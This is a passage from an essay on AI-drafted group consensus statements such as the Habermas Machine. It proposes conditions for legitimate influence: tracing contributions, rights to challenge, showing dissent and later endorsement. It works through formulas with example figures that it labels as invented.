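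They conclude that officials should use these tools as a compass for possible directions, not as a source of binding decisions. They also warn that politicians could use the results to justify decisions they had already made.

If every collective view is partly the product of a procedure, the drafter's involvement can't by itself show that a statement isn't the group's own. To decide whether it is, we need to know which kinds of influence the members could reasonably accept.

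### Four conditions for legitimate influence

To judge whether agreement is the group's own, it seems worth testing whether members can trace what happened to their contributions, refuse the text, and see the dissent, and whether they still endorse the text later.

Zaghouani proposes a way to meet the first. Software would split a statement into short clauses and measure how similar each clause is to each member's contribution. It would then delete a contribution, draft the clause again and see whether it changes. Participants could challenge any clause that misrepresents them. Zaghouani suggests a basic limit of three challenges per round, with more for people whose views are rare:

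allowance = 3 + 2 × (1 − *p*),

where *p* is the share of the contributions that belong to the person's cluster of opinion. Before rounding, somebody in a cluster with 20 per cent of the contributions would get 4.6 challenges, and somebody in one with 80 per cent would get 3.4. Nobody has tested this system yet.

The software would correctly trace the speed-limit statement's mention of pollution to the man who raised it, even though the statement opposes what he wanted. Tracing can also be too strict. In the session on compulsory voting, the winning proposal did not come from any participant, so a rule that every clause must have a human source would have excluded an idea that the members liked. Tracing is therefore more useful as information for people who want to challenge a statement than as a test the statement must pass.

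The minimum wage example shows why the right to refuse isn't enough. All five members were free to reject £9.10, and all five accepted it. The right protects them from anything worse than the fallback, but the drafter still picks the figure. Giving each member a veto creates the opposite problem, because with a fallback of £11 at least one member would block any change. Members need to be able to propose rival texts as well as reject the drafter's.

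To show the dissent, Zaghouani would require every draft to include a line that names an unresolved conflict of values. He would also change how the software chooses between drafts:

score = *α* × endorsement + *β* × coverage + *γ* × diversity − *δ* × erasure.

Coverage measures how well the draft represents the main clusters of opinion, diversity does the same for minority clusters, and erasure rises when the draft omits important criticisms. The figures below are invented.

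| Draft | Endorsement | Coverage | Diversity | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises young people "a greater voice" | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Names the dispute over parental influence | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

With equal weights of 0.25, the vague draft scores 0.25 and the franker one 0.525. If the three measures other than endorsement are weighted equally, the vague draft wins only when endorsement gets more than about 68 per cent of the total weight. Because the choice of weights can change which draft wins, Zaghouani wants facilitators and participants' representatives to agree on limits for the weights before the deliberation starts.

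DeepMind's control cohort complicates the case for showing dissent, because its members read one another's opinions and did not converge. If members of the mediated groups had also read one another's opinions before their final vote, some of their agreement might have disappeared. An agreement that depends on members not knowing how many others object is fragile, and they would soon find out if the government acted on it. But people may also keep a view because they see that others share it, and not because of any argument, so a drop in agreement wouldn't prove that the agreement had been false. Organisers should probably show the objections without names, since being the only named dissenter in a group of five would be uncomfortable.

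Requiring later endorsement would distinguish C, who kept her new view for a month, from B, who didn't. But an illegitimate influence can still pass this test. In the experiments with slanted writing assistants, warning people about the bias after the task made no difference to the attitude shift. A member could still endorse a slanted statement a month later, even after learning about the slant. A legitimate influence can also fail the test, because a member may withdraw her support for a good reason, such as new evidence on how 16-year-olds vote. Organisers should therefore ask members why they still agree or no longer do, and show them a draft that argues the other way.

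No single condition is enough, but showing the dissent is a sensible place to start. Members can't use a right to refuse well if they don't know what the others object to. The Habermas Machine already collects each member's ratings and critiques, so before the last vote it could show everyone the spread of ratings and the objections that the revised draft did not address.
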